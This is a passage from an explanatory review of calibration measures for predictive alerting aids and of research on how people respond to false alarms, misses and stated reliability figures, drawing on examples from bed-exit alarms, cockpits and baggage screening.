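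ECE is also hard to measure. When a score can take any value between 0 and 1, almost no two cases share the same score, so an engineer has to group cases into bins and compare each bin's average score with how often the event occurred. The result can depend heavily on how the bins are chosen. Gopalan and Hu illustrate this with two equally common kinds of case, one that is never an event and one that always is. A predictor that displays 50% for both is perfectly calibrated. If it instead displays slightly under 50% for the non-events and slightly over 50% for the events, its ECE rises to almost 0.5. With an odd number of equal-width bins, both values fall into the middle bin and the measured error is zero. With an even number, a boundary at 50% separates them and the measured error is close to 0.5.

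Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025) proved in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* that no method can guarantee a low ECE for every possible population unless it usually produces a limited number of distinct displayed values. Choosing better bins would therefore not be enough to remove the difficulty. Platt scaling, for example, produces a smooth curve and so cannot offer this guarantee. Rounding the display to a few fixed values would make its ECE testable, but each value would then cover a band of scores, which restricts moving the threshold as described above. A continuous display allows the threshold to be set anywhere, but nobody can fully verify its calibration.

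One alternative, distance from calibration, measures the smallest change that would make the predictions perfectly calibrated. It can be estimated from data, but it can mislead a person who acts by a cutoff. In an example from Rossellini and colleagues, 75% of cases are events, and a forecaster displays slightly less than 75% for the events and slightly more for the non-events. A tiny change would make every forecast a calibrated 75%, but a user with a cutoff of exactly 75% would get every case wrong.

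### Calibration for someone who acts by a cutoff

Several newer measures concentrate on the errors that affect decisions. They differ in which decisions they cover and in how much data they need.

**Selective calibration** requires the displayed figures to be true among the cases that pass some selection. Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay (2022), in *Calibrated Selective Classification*, define it as

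E[Y | f = s, g = 1] = s

for every value s that the selected cases can have, where g is 1 if the system accepts a case and 0 if it rejects it. If "accept" means "alert", this is precisely the property that a figure beside an alert needs. The proof above shows that it follows automatically when f is calibrated and g is a cut on f. When g uses other features, the designer has to test for it or train the selector to achieve it. The condition says nothing about silent cases, nor does it show that the cutoff is a sensible one. The aid in the table fails the condition, with an average gap of 0.12 among its alerts.

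Fisch and colleagues developed the idea for models that can abstain. They left the original model unchanged and trained a second, small network to reject cases whose probabilities were likely to be wrong. An alerting aid can't always abstain, because a patient may need help even when the aid can't estimate the risk reliably. But it could withhold only its confidence, sounding the alert and leaving the percentage blank. The designer could then set separate rules for when to alert and when to show a figure.

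A selector that withholds some confidence scores reduces coverage, the share of cases for which the system gives a score. Fisch and colleagues proved that, at any required level of coverage, some selector makes calibration no worse, but there may be none that makes it perfect. Zollo and colleagues add that calibration, unlike accuracy, may not improve steadily as the selector rejects more cases, so a selector trained for one level of coverage may do worse at another.

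Setting the coverage needs only unlabelled cases. By Fisch and colleagues' bound, about 600 are enough to be 95% sure that coverage is no more than five percentage points below the target. Calibration needs known outcomes, and they give no comparable guarantee for it. They tried their method on a model that predicts lung cancer within six years of a CT scan. They trained the selector on 6,282 scans from a national trial at 33 hospitals, then tested it on 1,337 scans from Massachusetts General Hospital. Calibration among the accepted scans was better than with the other selection methods they tried, but results varied more than in their image-recognition tests, which had far more data. They warn that success on a new population is not guaranteed.

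*Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) defines **decision calibration** for a set of users who assign different losses to each kind of error. A predictor is decision calibrated for the set if the average loss each user would calculate from the displayed probabilities equals the average loss they actually incur, both under their own best rule and under the best rules of the other users. This guarantee is weaker than that of perfect calibration, but it still means that each user's average loss is the one they expected and that they could not lower it by adopting another user's rule.

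Whether a predictor is decision calibrated depends on which users the set includes. With only the user in the table, whose cutoff is 0.20, the predictor is decision calibrated. This user expects 230 false alarms and 190 misses, for a total loss of 990, and that is what happens. However, an aid that stayed silent for the cases displayed at 0.30 would have reduced the loss to 940. Once the set includes a user with a cutoff of 0.50, the predictor is no longer decision calibrated, because this user's alerts are right 80% of the time when the display implies 70%. A designer who wants to be free to move the threshold later therefore needs decision calibration for every cutoff that might be used, even if only one is in use now.

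Zhao and colleagues designed decision calibration for predictors that choose between many classes, such as skin diseases. The data needed to calibrate the full list of probabilities can grow exponentially with the number of classes. For users with a limited number of possible actions, the data needed to check and achieve decision calibration grows only polynomially with the number of actions, the number of classes and the precision required. In a test on images of skin lesions, a hospital choosing whether to treat would have suffered much larger losses than it would have expected from the original probabilities. After recalibration, the expected and actual losses nearly matched.

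They also proved that once a user's costs are fixed, a designer can reduce a decision-calibrated predictor to one calibrated figure per action without changing any of the user's best decisions. An aid that alerts or stays silent needs only two figures, PPV for alerts and 1 − NPV for silences. Users with other costs would need a different pair. The guarantees cover averages over many cases, not individual patients. Like the cost rule, they do not apply to a user who also looks at the image.

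**Cutoff calibration error**, which Rossellini and colleagues proposed, checks the display over every range of values:

cutoff calibration error = the largest value, over all intervals I, of |E[(Y − f) × 1{f in I}]|

The term 1{f in I} is 1 if the displayed probability lies in the interval and 0 otherwise, so the measure is the gap between the actual and implied numbers of events in the interval where that gap is largest, as a share of all cases. For the aid in the table it is 0.003, from an interval that contains only the cases displayed at 0.30. Dividing the measure by the share of cases in an interval gives an upper limit on the average error there. For the cases displayed at 0.30, the limit is 0.003/0.02, or 0.15, which equals their actual error. The limit is looser when alerts are rare. If an aid alerts for 5% of cases and has a cutoff calibration error of 0.01, PPV can differ from the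 average displayed probability by up to 20 percentage points.

The measure also limits how much a user can lose by trusting the display. If losses are scaled so that a false alarm counts as c and a miss as 1 − c, reinterpreting the figures without changing their order can lower the user's average loss by at most twice the cutoff calibration error. For the table, that limit is 300 per 10,000 cases in the original units, and the actual excess is 50. The limit does not cover reinterpretations that change the order, such as carrying an umbrella only when the forecast is between 20% and 50%. Rossellini and colleagues argue that nobody would use such a rule, which seems fair for most aids but would be less so for one whose highest scores often came from a faulty sensor.

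Unlike ECE, this measure can be estimated for any score. With 95% confidence, an estimate from n cases is within about 22.4/√n of the true value, so guaranteeing an error below 0.01 would take about five million cases. The estimate will usually be closer than this proven limit, because the limit has to hold for every possible population and every interval at once.

A designer who has already chosen a cutoff can check the range just above it with much less data. By the usual sampling formula, about 320 cases displayed near 30% are enough to estimate their true frequency to within about five percentage points. If these make up 2% of all cases, as in the table, the designer needs about 16,000 cases with known outcomes. A designer who moves the cutoff to a different part of the scale would need to do a new check there. Zollo and colleagues report that engineers typically fit recalibration methods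 on a few hundred to a few thousand cases.

*Scalable Utility-Aware Multiclass Calibration* (2025) extends the cutoff measure to predictors with many classes and to users with more general aims.

**Calibration decision loss** measures miscalibration as the most that any user could lose by taking the displayed probabilities literally instead of reinterpreting them in the best possible way, over all decisions with payoffs between 0 and 1. If it is small, a person can use any cutoff without losing much. Gopalan and Hu show that it always lies between the square of ECE and twice ECE, and their examples show why the range is so wide. If a predictor displays 50% for every case and the true frequency is 51%, ECE is 0.01 and a user whose cutoff lies between the two figures can lose 0.02. If the displayed values are spread evenly over the scale and each is one percentage point too high, ECE is again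 0.01, but the loss is at most about 0.0001 because, for any cutoff, only the few cases within one point of it get the wrong decision.

No finite sample is enough to check the full measure, because of its link with ECE. Gopalan and colleagues therefore limited the reinterpretations that count. If a reinterpretation must keep the confidence scores in the same order, the number of cases needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the desired precision, as it does for cutoff calibration error. If the reinterpretation only has to be smooth, there is still no finite sample that is enough.

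The same paper gives the best support for calibrating before anyone has chosen a threshold. Given enough data, isotonic regression finds a single correction that is at least as good for every user as any other order-preserving correction. For the aid in the table, it would change 0.30 to 0.15 and 0.70 to 0.80. Rossellini and colleagues also proved that isotonic regression reduces cutoff calibration error towards zero as data accumulate, whereas Platt scaling can leave an error that no amount of data removes.

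Even this correction can affect the alerts. If the cutoff of 0.20 applies to the corrected probability, the aid stops alerting for the 200 cases now displayed at 0.15, and the number of alerts drops from 500 to 300. If the cutoff applies to the original score, all 500 alerts continue, including 200 whose displayed probability is now too low to justify an alert. The team in charge of the display has to know which value the alert software uses.

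### A bed-exit alarm with few cases near its thresholds

Park, Bold and Cha (2026), in *Sensor Modality Versus Pretraining for Recognising Bed-Exit–Relevant Postural Transitions*, tested a model that could warn hospital staff when a patient starts to get out of bed. They used public recordings of 30 healthy volunteers who wore a smartphone at the waist and moved between lying, sitting, standing and walking on instruction. The model gave each overlapping 2.56-second window of the recordings a probability of being a bed exit, defined as a movement from lying to sitting or standing. Of the 7,978 windows, 169 were bed exits.

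The model was excellent by the usual measures, with an AUC of 0.998 and an average displayed probability of 2.0%, close to the observed rate of 2.1%. Windows in the lowest tenth of the probability scale had an average displayed probability of 0.05% and an observed frequency of 0.09%. In the highest tenth, the figures were 98.5% and 99.3%. Nearly all windows had displayed probabilities close to 0 or 1.

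The thresholds that Park and colleagues tried all lay in this sparse middle range:

| Alert threshold | Sensitivity (hit rate) | Bed-exit windows detected, of 169 | False alarms per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 94.1% | 159 | 4.0 |
| 0.35 | 92.9% | 157 | 2.9 |
| 0.50 | 89.9% | 152 | 2.2 |
| 0.70 | 87.0% | 147 | 0.7 |

Only 12 bed-exit windows had probabilities between 0.20 and 0.70. The false alarm rates suggest that perhaps 10 to 20 other windows did too. About 20 to 30 windows are far too few to tell whether the actual probability behind a displayed 35% is 20%, 35% or 50%. The reported calibration therefore supports the percentages shown beside the clearest alerts, but not those beside the alerts that a change of threshold would add or remove.

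On a real ward, more scores would probably fall in the middle range. The main test used only windows that fell entirely within one movement or posture, but a device that monitors continuously must also judge windows that include the start or end of a movement. When Park and colleagues included these, sensitivity fell from 93.7% to 83.3%. The recordings also didn't show staff turning, repositioning or helping patients, which could produce more ambiguous scores. For this reason, Park and colleagues say their false alarm rates do not predict the rates on a ward.

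The base rate would also fall. Suppose a patient leaves the bed five times a day and each exit fills about one and a half windows, as in the recordings. Bed exits would then make up about 0.01% of windows instead of 2.1%. Even if the model scored bed exits and other movements exactly as it did in the study, by the odds formula only about one in three windows displayed at 99% would be a bed exit.

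## How people respond when alerts are often wrong

An aid that monitors for rare events will usually give more false alarms than true ones, and the people who work with it learn this. After ten false bed-exit alarms, a nurse may be slow to answer the next one or may not go at all. The alert threshold therefore affects both how often alerts and silences are right and how people act on them.

### The cry wolf effect

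When the threshold is low, people receive many false alarms and begin to answer alerts more slowly or not at all. Researchers call this the cry wolf effect, after a book by Shlomo Breznitz. When the threshold is high, the aid misses more events, so people stop treating its silence as a sign of safety and spend time checking for themselves. In Meyer's terms, false alarms should reduce compliance and misses should reduce reliance.

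The cry wolf effect is weaker when people can check an alert. Schuler describes four experiments by Manzey and colleagues (2014), in which participants ran a simulated chemical plant while doing a second task. The share of alarms that were true (PPV) ranged from 0.10 to 0.90. When participants could not check the alarms, they ignored many of them at low PPV. When they could check, they ignored far fewer, even if checking took more effort. They began ignoring alarms again when the second task became more demanding.

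A low miss rate also has a drawback. Colcombe (2006), in *Integrating Imperfect Automated Aids into a Multi-Task Situations*, explains that people who have learned to rely on an aid's silence may stop checking the underlying data and so overlook the rare event the aid misses. Researchers call this complacency, and it is worst at the aid's first miss, before the user has any reason to expect one.

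Experiments disagree on whether false alarms affect only compliance and misses only reliance. In a flight simulation by Dixon and Wickens (2006), summarised by Schuler, participants flew missions while an aid monitored their gauges for failures. False alarms mainly hurt gauge monitoring and misses mainly hurt the other tasks, much as Meyer's distinction predicts. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) compared an aid that made only false alarms with one that made only misses. According to Schuler, the misses affected only reliance, but the false alarms affected both compliance and reliance. Participants who received the false alarms also did worse on a tracking task than those with no aid.

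In each of those aids, either the alerts or the silences were always right. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, tested whether the asymmetry would persist when an aid made both kinds of error. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred grids of nine digits. Before each image, a red cue indicated that the 3 was present or a green cue that it was absent. For two groups, green cues were right 90% of the time, while red cues were right 75% of the time for one group and 95% for the other. The group with the more accurate red cues relied on the green cues, but the other group did not rely on them at all. For the remaining two groups, red cues were right 90% of the time and the accuracy of green cues varied, which made no detectable difference to compliance with the red cues.

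One proposed explanation, that people notice false alarms more easily than misses, doesn't fit the experiment well because the students saw a coloured cue on every trial and learned afterwards whether they had answered correctly. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may be more afraid of missing something than of raising a false alarm, so any sign of unreliability makes them check for themselves. With only 15 students per group, the experiment could easily have failed to detect a small effect on compliance.

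If the asymmetry is real, a low threshold can partly defeat its purpose. Lowering the example aid's threshold from 2 to 1 makes its silences more accurate but cuts PPV from 54% to 22%. Users who judge the aid by its alerts may then trust its silences less.

Gérard and Manzey (2010) concluded that people react more strongly to misses than to false alarms. In their experiment, as Schuler reports it, blind compliance (acting on an alert without checking it) fell by roughly 25% when PPV dropped from 90% to 70%. Blind reliance (trusting the absence of an alert without checking) fell by as much when NPV dropped only from 98% to 93%. However, the share of wrong alerts tripled, from 10% to 30%, and the share of wrong silences grew to 3.5 times its earlier level, from 2% to 7%, so people who responded to the relative increase in errors would have reacted about equally to both.

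### Probability matching

Some people respond to alerts about as often as the alerts are right. If 70% of alerts are true, they respond to about 70% of all alerts. Psychologists call this probability matching, and it is usually a poor policy for someone who has no other information about each case.

Suppose alerts are right 70% of the time, and answering a false alert is as bad as ignoring a true one. A user who answers every alert makes the right choice 70% of the time. A user who answers a random 70% of alerts is right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), because the ignored alerts are as likely to be true as the answered ones.

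The loss can be much larger when misses are worse than false alarms. At threshold 1, the example aid's alerts are right 22% of the time, and a miss counts 19 times as much as a false alarm. For every 100 alerts, a user who answers all of them loses 78, one for each false alarm. A user who ignores them all loses 418, 19 for each of the 22 missed events. A user who matches probabilities answers only 22 of the alerts and has an expected loss of about 343. A user who can't tell the alerts apart does best by answering all of them if PPV is above the cutoff a/(a + b), and none otherwise.

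Matching is harder to criticise when the user has more information. If PPV is 60%, a baggage screener who acts on 60% of alerts may have looked at each image and picked out the true alerts, which is a good policy. A response rate alone therefore doesn't show whether someone is using an aid badly.

Group averages can also look like probability matching when few individuals are matching. In *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, Schuler and Yang had 41 students keep a drifting circle centred on a screen while an aid warned them of people in surveillance photographs. The students could see only one task at a time, and switching took half a second. Alerts were right 70% of the time and silences 84%. Over 100 trials, average blind compliance rose from 29% to 54%, and average blind reliance rose from 44% to 65%. Both averages moved towards the aid's accuracy, as they would under probability matching.

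By the last quarter of the experiment, however, about three-quarters of the individual students acted on either more than 90% or fewer than 10% of alerts without checking them, and the two extremes were about equally common. Schuler and Yang call the first pattern extreme use and the second extreme disuse. "Disuse" may be too harsh, because a student who checked every alert before acting would also fall below 10%. The students' scores on the photographs stayed about the same throughout, while their tracking scores rose by nearly 30% as they learned to use the aid to free their attention for tracking.

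When people can't check alerts, all-or-nothing responses are common and often sensible. In the first chemical plant experiment, most participants answered either at least 90% of alarms or at most 10%. Participants answered 10% or fewer only where the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alarms that were correct, was 0.5 or lower.

### Break-even accuracy

An aid can be so inaccurate that people do worse with it than without it. The accuracy below which this happens is the aid's break-even accuracy, most often given as 70%. That figure comes from a synthesis by Wickens and Dixon (2007), which Schuler summarises. The synthesis took 35 data points from 20 studies that compared performance on the same task with and without a diagnostic aid, and fitted a line relating the aid's benefit to its reliability. The benefit changed from negative to positive at a reliability of about 0.70.

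"Reliability" here meant a single figure for how often the aid was right, without separating alerts from silences. As in the studies described earlier, the same figure could stand for different measures. In the Dixon and Wickens flight simulation, the aids in both imperfect conditions were "67% reliable". One aid made 10 hits and 5 false alarms, so 67% was its PPV. The other made 10 hits and 5 misses, so 67% was its hit rate.

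Workload affected which task suffered when an aid was poor. Wickens and Dixon found that people with an unreliable aid protected their performance on the concurrent task. A busy pilot, for example, might keep flying accurately but detect fewer of the events that the aid was supposed to help with. A test that measured only flying would miss the drop in detection, and a test of detection alone might underestimate how much a busy pilot depends on the aid.

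The 70% figure is a useful warning about poor aids, but it isn't a general design limit. Reliability accounted for only 41% of the variation between the data points. The break-even point should also depend on how well people perform unaided, since an aid that would hold back an expert might help a novice. When events are rare, overall accuracy is a poor measure of an aid's value. At a threshold of 0.5, the example aid is only 70% accurate, but that threshold is best if misses are about 50 times as bad as false alarms.

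The break-even point depends on people as well as aids, because a user could ignore a bad aid and do no worse than without it, apart from the distraction. Wickens and Colcombe put the point at around 75% reliability and note that people may keep depending on a less reliable aid even when they would do better to ignore it. *Leaving money on the table* (2025) found in a study of 127 participants that people can also fail to benefit fully from good aids.

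Schuler's meta-analysis examined how an aid's accuracy affects people's behavior, rather than their performance. It covered 22 studies in which people used an imperfect aid while also doing a second task, and it analyzed PPV and NPV separately. For every 10-percentage-point increase in PPV, blind compliance rose by about 7 points and checking fell by about 5. For every 10-point increase in NPV, blind reliance rose and checking fell by about 9 points each. The thresholds were a PPV of about 70% for alerts and an NPV of about 60% for silences. People tended to follow the aid without checking above these values and to check below them.

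Schuler points out that these crossing points are close to Wickens and Dixon's 70% break-even point, and concludes that people check appropriately. But the two analyses measured accuracy differently, which weakens the comparison. The baggage aid described earlier is right in 91% of all its outputs, well above the break-even point, but its PPV is only 60%, in the range where people tend to check. The crossing points are also uncertain, because only three of the articles reported how often people checked alerts and only two reported how often they checked silences.

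### Pilots who did better with more false alarms

Work by Wickens and Colcombe suggests that raising the threshold may not be the right remedy if false alarms make people ignore alerts. They had student pilots use a joystick to keep a cursor inside a target while watching a traffic display for aircraft that would come within three miles. A new aircraft appeared every 10 seconds. In the first experiment, the aid made as many misses as false alarms. For the second, Wickens and Colcombe recruited 12 new pilots and lowered the threshold so that the aid made four false alarms for every miss.

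| | Equal numbers of misses and false alarms | Four false alarms per miss |
|---|---|---|
| Aid's d′ | 1.33 | 1.54 |
| Aid's PPV | 78% | About 70% |
| Pilots' d′ for detecting conflicts | 1.89 | 3.38 |
| Pilots' tracking error (lower is better) | 273.7 | 244.7 |

The pilots with the lower threshold were much better at telling conflicts from safe passes, and their tracking error was about 11% lower. Wickens and Colcombe attribute the better tracking to pilots relying on the aid. Because it missed fewer conflicts, pilots spent less effort watching the traffic display when the aid was silent. They showed some sign of a cry wolf effect, responding about a second more slowly when the tracking task was easy. The delay may have helped their accuracy, because a conflict becomes easier to judge as the aircraft get closer.

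Wickens and Colcombe describe the large improvement in detection as not yet explained. The second aid was slightly better than the first, but they doubt that this accounts for the size of the improvement. They compared two separate groups of 12 pilots, so some of it may have come from differences between the groups.

The experiment was also a mild test of the cry wolf effect. Quadrupling the ratio of false alarms to misses lowered PPV only from 78% to about 70%, because roughly half of the aircraft were on conflicting paths. If only 5% of the aircraft had been on conflicting paths, the second aid's PPV would have been about 10%, or nine false alarms for each true one, with the same hit rate and false alarm rate. Wickens and Colcombe warn against extending their result to systems in which events are so rare that PPV falls well below 50%. The result supports accepting some extra false alarms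 to avoid misses, but does not show that pilots would tolerate nine for each true alarm.

By contrast, Colcombe's dissertation, which used the same kind of cockpit display in four experiments, found that aids with higher false alarm rates made users worse at the other tasks, with more tracking error and less accurate working memory. Both results are plausible because lowering the threshold has two opposite effects. Users can pay less attention to the display while the aid is silent, but alerts interrupt them more often, and they need time to resume the other task after each interruption. Which effect is larger probably depends on the number of alerts and how easily users can resume the other task. Wickens and Colcombe describe the earlier experiments on this question as ambiguous, and their own work does not settle it because their results on tracking error disagree.

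### Adjusting alarms to the patient

Hospitals often try to reduce false and unnecessary alarms by replacing a monitor's default limits with limits that suit the patient. In *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings*, Shanmugham, Strawderman and colleagues (2018) tested this in a simulated ward with 30 nurses and nursing assistants, 15 for each setting. Each participant looked after three mannequins, one of them connected to a monitor, while making calls, entering test results and giving medicine. The monitor produced 18 alarms with the default limits and 11 with the adjusted ones.

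Participants addressed 69% of the alarms in the default setting and 87% in the adjusted one. The share of wrong responses fell from 9.5% to 2.6%, and participants rated their workload lower. The results are encouraging, but two features of the experiment limit what we can conclude from them about thresholds.

First, the seven alarms that Shanmugham and colleagues removed all needed no action. The eight that did need action remained, so the share of useful alarms rose from 44% to 73%. Raising a real threshold would usually remove some useful alarms too. Second, a higher response rate does not necessarily mean better care. The response rates correspond to about 12 alarms addressed per person in the default setting and 9 or 10 in the adjusted one. Twelve responses would have been enough to cover all eight useful alarms, so the lower rate in the default setting could partly reflect nurses sensibly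 skipping alarms that needed no action.

### Why users struggle to set their own thresholds

Nurses and pilots may find it hard to set their own alert thresholds well, although their knowledge of the work makes the idea appealing. Meyer and Sheridan (2017), in *The Intricacies of User Adjustments of Alerting Thresholds*, analysed when users could do this well and identified two obstacles. Users have difficulty working out the correct setting, especially because they react strongly to false alarms, and difficulty collecting the information they would need.

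The example aid illustrates both obstacles. At threshold 1, a user who sees 100 cases gets about 15 false alarms and less than one miss. Raising the threshold to 2 cuts the false alarms to about two but increases the misses to between two and three. If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the change does more harm than good, but in a single week the user might see only the drop in false alarms.

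The user would need about 50 real events to estimate the hit rate at threshold 1 to within 10 percentage points. At a base rate of 5%, that means following up about 1,000 cases, including every case without an alert. A designer with records from many hospitals can do this much more easily than a nurse on one ward. But the user may know things the designer doesn't, such as how much harm a delayed response would do to a particular patient. Meyer and Sheridan's analysis is therefore a reason to help users choose the setting, or to limit its range, rather than to ignore what they know.

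Meyer and Bitan (2002), in *Why better operators receive worse warnings*, pointed out that people who control a system affect how often things go wrong in it. A skilled plant operator, for example, corrects small problems early, so fewer dangerous events occur. This lowers the base rate and therefore PPV. They also demonstrated the effect in an experiment.

Suppose two operators use the example aid with the threshold at 1. Dangerous events make up 5% of cases for the first operator and 1% for the second, who is better at preventing them. Alerts are right 22% of the time for the first operator but only 5% of the time for the second. The better operator therefore has more reason to distrust the alerts and is more exposed to the cry wolf effect. A label showing the plant's average PPV would be wrong for both operators. A manager who judged control rooms by the percentage of alarms that were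 true would rank the better operator's room below the other.

The two operators also need different thresholds. If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm for both, the earlier formula gives a threshold of 1 for the first operator and about 1.8 for the better one. Setting the better operator's threshold correctly would require estimating how many events that operator prevents, which is hard because prevented events leave no record.

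### Whether users notice a change in reliability

An aid's accuracy can change after people have become used to it, because of a worn sensor, a software update or a different mix of cases. Users who notice tend to adjust slowly and unevenly. Schuler summarises two studies by Hutchinson and colleagues in which participants classified vessels with an aid. In the first (2022), the aid's accuracy either stayed at 75% or varied between 55% and 95%. Participants who started with the less accurate aid gradually used it more when it improved, while those who started with the more accurate one cut back more sharply when it got worse. In the second (2023), with aids that were 60% or 90% accurate, participants used the aid too little at first and adjusted slowly.

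Small losses of accuracy are especially hard to notice. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 60 people used aids that started at 75% or 90% reliability and then lost 0%, 5% or 10% without warning. The errors were either false alarms or misses. The analysis estimated the loss at which a participant had a 50% chance of having reported a failure after 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 trials. This loss became smaller the longer people used the aid. At 80 and 100 trials it was consistently larger for the aid that started at 90%, and people were less likely to report a failure in that aid when the loss was small.

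This is the opposite of what one would expect statistically. Over 100 trials, a drop from 90% to 85% raises the expected number of errors from 10 to 15, while a drop from 75% to 70% raises it from 25 to 30. The first change is easier to distinguish from chance because the number of errors varies less when errors are rare. One explanation is that a good record makes people slower to suspect a fault. Another is that people react to the total number of errors they see. The better aid would make about 15 errors after its decline, while a 75% aid would make about 25 without any decline.

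Changes that leave overall accuracy the same can also matter to a user. At threshold 1, the example aid is right for 84% of events and 84% of non-events, so its overall accuracy is 84% at any base rate. If the base rate falls from 5% to 1%, a user or maintenance team that tracks overall accuracy will see no change, even though a much smaller share of the alerts will be right.

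## Telling users how likely an alert is to be right

Users learn an aid's accuracy slowly from experience, so designers often state it. The simplest statement, such as "54% of alerts are right", gives one figure for a whole class of outputs. The designer must choose which measure of accuracy to state and how many classes of alert the aid should have.

### Why a high hit rate can mislead

Du, Huang and Yang (2019), in *Not all information is equal*, describe an airport security officer whose aid alerts for 95% of bags that hold a threat and stays silent for 95% of bags that don't. One bag in 100 holds a threat, so in 10,000 bags the aid alerts for 95 of the 100 that hold threats and 495 of the 9,900 that are harmless. Only 95 of its 590 alerts, or 16%, are right.

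An officer who hears that the aid has a hit rate of 95% may mistake this for its PPV. Du and colleagues give several reasons why people struggle to work out the PPV from the hit rate. People may not know the base rate, or may ignore it if they do. They may also confuse the two figures, since both seem to describe how well the aid identifies threats. The aid's overall accuracy is also 95%, so giving the officer that figure instead would be just as misleading.

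Du and colleagues add that, if we ignore how serious a missed threat is, the officer needs to check only 16 of every 100 alerted bags and can spend the rest of the time on other work. But the officer can't tell which 16 without checking all 100. The 16% figure can only help the officer decide whether alerts as a group are worth checking, and at an airport they presumably are.

### Three figures compared in a drone task

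Du and colleagues expected a figure to help users more if it was specific to what the aid had just done and users could act on it without further calculation. PPV and NPV meet both conditions. Overall accuracy is easy to act on but combines alerts and silences. The hit rate and the correct-rejection rate (the share of non-events for which the aid stays silent) are specific, but users have to combine them with the base rate before acting on them.

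The experiment used much the same task as Schuler and Yang's. Students tracked a drifting circle while an aid checked photographs for people, and they had to leave the tracking display to look at the photographs themselves. Du and colleagues analysed data from 60 of the 61 students who took part. Each student completed 50 ten-second trials with a less accurate aid and 50 with a more accurate one. A threat was present in 30% of the trials, but the students had to estimate this themselves.

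Each student saw one kind of figure, which stayed on the screen throughout:

| Figure shown | Less accurate aid | More accurate aid |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 74% | 90% |
| PPV and NPV | 54% and 92% | 78% and 97% |
| Hit rate and correct-rejection rate | 87% and 69% | 93% and 89% |

Before starting, the students practised calculating their figure from an example until they got it right, so they understood the figures better than most users would.

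The next table gives the average results, with the less accurate aid before the slash and the more accurate one after it. Compliance and reliance here include only cases where the student followed the aid without looking at the photographs.

| | Overall accuracy | PPV and NPV | Hit and correct-rejection rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (0–100) | 53 / 77 | 53 / 72 | 59 / 70 |
| Compliance | 32% / 58% | 18% / 48% | 33% / 55% |
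| Reliance | 47% / 80% | 84% / 91% | 38% / 60% |
| Detection accuracy | 84% / 90% | 86% / 91% | 85% / 90% |
| Tracking score (out of 10) | 6.7 / 7.9 | 7.0 / 7.9 | 6.0 / 7.1 |
| Total score (out of 15) | 10.6 / 12.2 | 11.0 / 12.2 | 9.9 / 11.4 |

The kind of figure students saw had no significant effect on trust, compliance or detection accuracy, but a large effect on reliance. With the less accurate aid, students who saw predictive values didn't check the photographs 84% of the times the aid was silent, about twice as often as the other groups. Students who saw hit and correct-rejection rates checked the most and had the lowest tracking scores. Their total scores were significantly lower than those of the other two groups, which did not differ significantly from each other.

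Du and colleagues suggest that trust did not differ because the students judged the aid by its actual performance, which was the same for every group. They also note that a single rating scale may have been too crude to detect a difference.

They treat the predictive values as the best rates of compliance and reliance, so that a student whose aid has an NPV of 92% should rely on 92% of its silences. This is probability matching, which makes little sense for a student who can't tell which silences are wrong. The scoring rules give a better test. A correct detection decision was worth at most 5 points, so with the less accurate aid, checking a silence could gain at most about 0.4 points on average, while checking an alert could gain up to 2.3. Both checks also took time away from tracking.

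By this reckoning, the students who saw predictive values behaved sensibly. They usually relied on the aid when it was silent and usually looked at the photographs after an alert. Du and colleagues consider the low compliance with alerts a failing and attribute it partly to boredom, since students told them that tracking was dull and that they preferred looking at the photographs. Boredom may have contributed, but checking is often worthwhile when 46% of alerts are wrong.

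Telling students the aid's overall accuracy worked nearly as well as telling them the predictive values in this experiment, but this may not hold when events are rare. The less accurate aid had an overall accuracy of 74% and a PPV of 54%, so a student who took the first figure as the chance that an alert was right would have been off by 20 percentage points. In the airport example, the same mistake would produce an error of 79 points.

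Du and colleagues also cite research in which people reasoned more accurately with counts than with percentages. "Of 590 alerts, 95 were right" might therefore be clearer than "16%", but they did not test this.

### Combat identification and other earlier studies

Earlier experiments had produced conflicting results on whether stating an aid's reliability helps. Du and colleagues think this may be partly because participants were given different figures in different experiments.

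Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) studied an aid that helped people distinguish friendly soldiers from hostile ones. The aid was always right when it identified a soldier as a friend, but a soldier it labelled "unknown" could be friendly, hostile or neutral. Telling half the participants the aid's positive predictive value (PPV) improved their trust and reliance. Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) instead gave people the hit rate of an aid that corrected abnormal gauge readings, describing it as "slightly under 100%" or "slightly above 50%". They found no sign that this improved trust or performance.

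The contrast fits Du and colleagues' explanation but is weak evidence for it. The two experiments used different tasks, and Bagheri and Jamieson compared their participants with those of a previous study instead of including a group without the figure. Du and colleagues' experiment is a better test, because everyone did the same task with the same aids and only the figure differed.

How the aid displays the figure matters too. Bryant (2009), in *Combat Identification (15au)*, summarises three experiments on trust and reliability from a Canadian defence research project. In the third, participants distinguished targets better when the aid's reliability was shown by a graphic that visibly degraded. They also relied on the aid more appropriately when this information was part of the main display than when it was separate. This seems to be the experiment that Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson published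 in 2011, which compared pie charts with a random mesh pattern.

In an experiment by Fletcher and colleagues (2017), also described by Du and colleagues, participants decided whether simulated sonar returns came from a target. Rings on the display showed how likely a target was, but they did not make participants better at distinguishing targets from noise. Stating the likelihood didn't improve detection in the drone task either, but it helped people decide when to look, which gave them more time for tracking.

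### Two thresholds on one score

A single PPV averages over weak and strong alerts. A graded system sorts alerts by the strength of the evidence into two or more levels, each with its own PPV. Researchers call such systems likelihood alarms to distinguish them from alarms that become more urgent as a danger approaches, such as a collision warning that may sound a caution and then an alarm as the time to impact runs out.

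The designer creates the levels by placing several thresholds on one score. The table shows the example aid, with its d′ of 2 and base rate of 5%, split at the thresholds of 1 and 2 used earlier:

| Output | Score | Cases per 10,000 | Events | Share that are events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | Below 1 | 8,072 | 79 | 1% |
| Warning | 1 to 2 | 1,462 | 171 | 12% |
| Alarm | Above 2 | 466 | 250 | 54% |

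Without the second threshold, all 1,928 alerts would look the same and 22% would be right. That 22% is the weighted average of the two levels, so if alarms are right more often than that, warnings must be right less often. The second threshold doesn't improve the detector, but it lets users see which alerts are more likely to be right.

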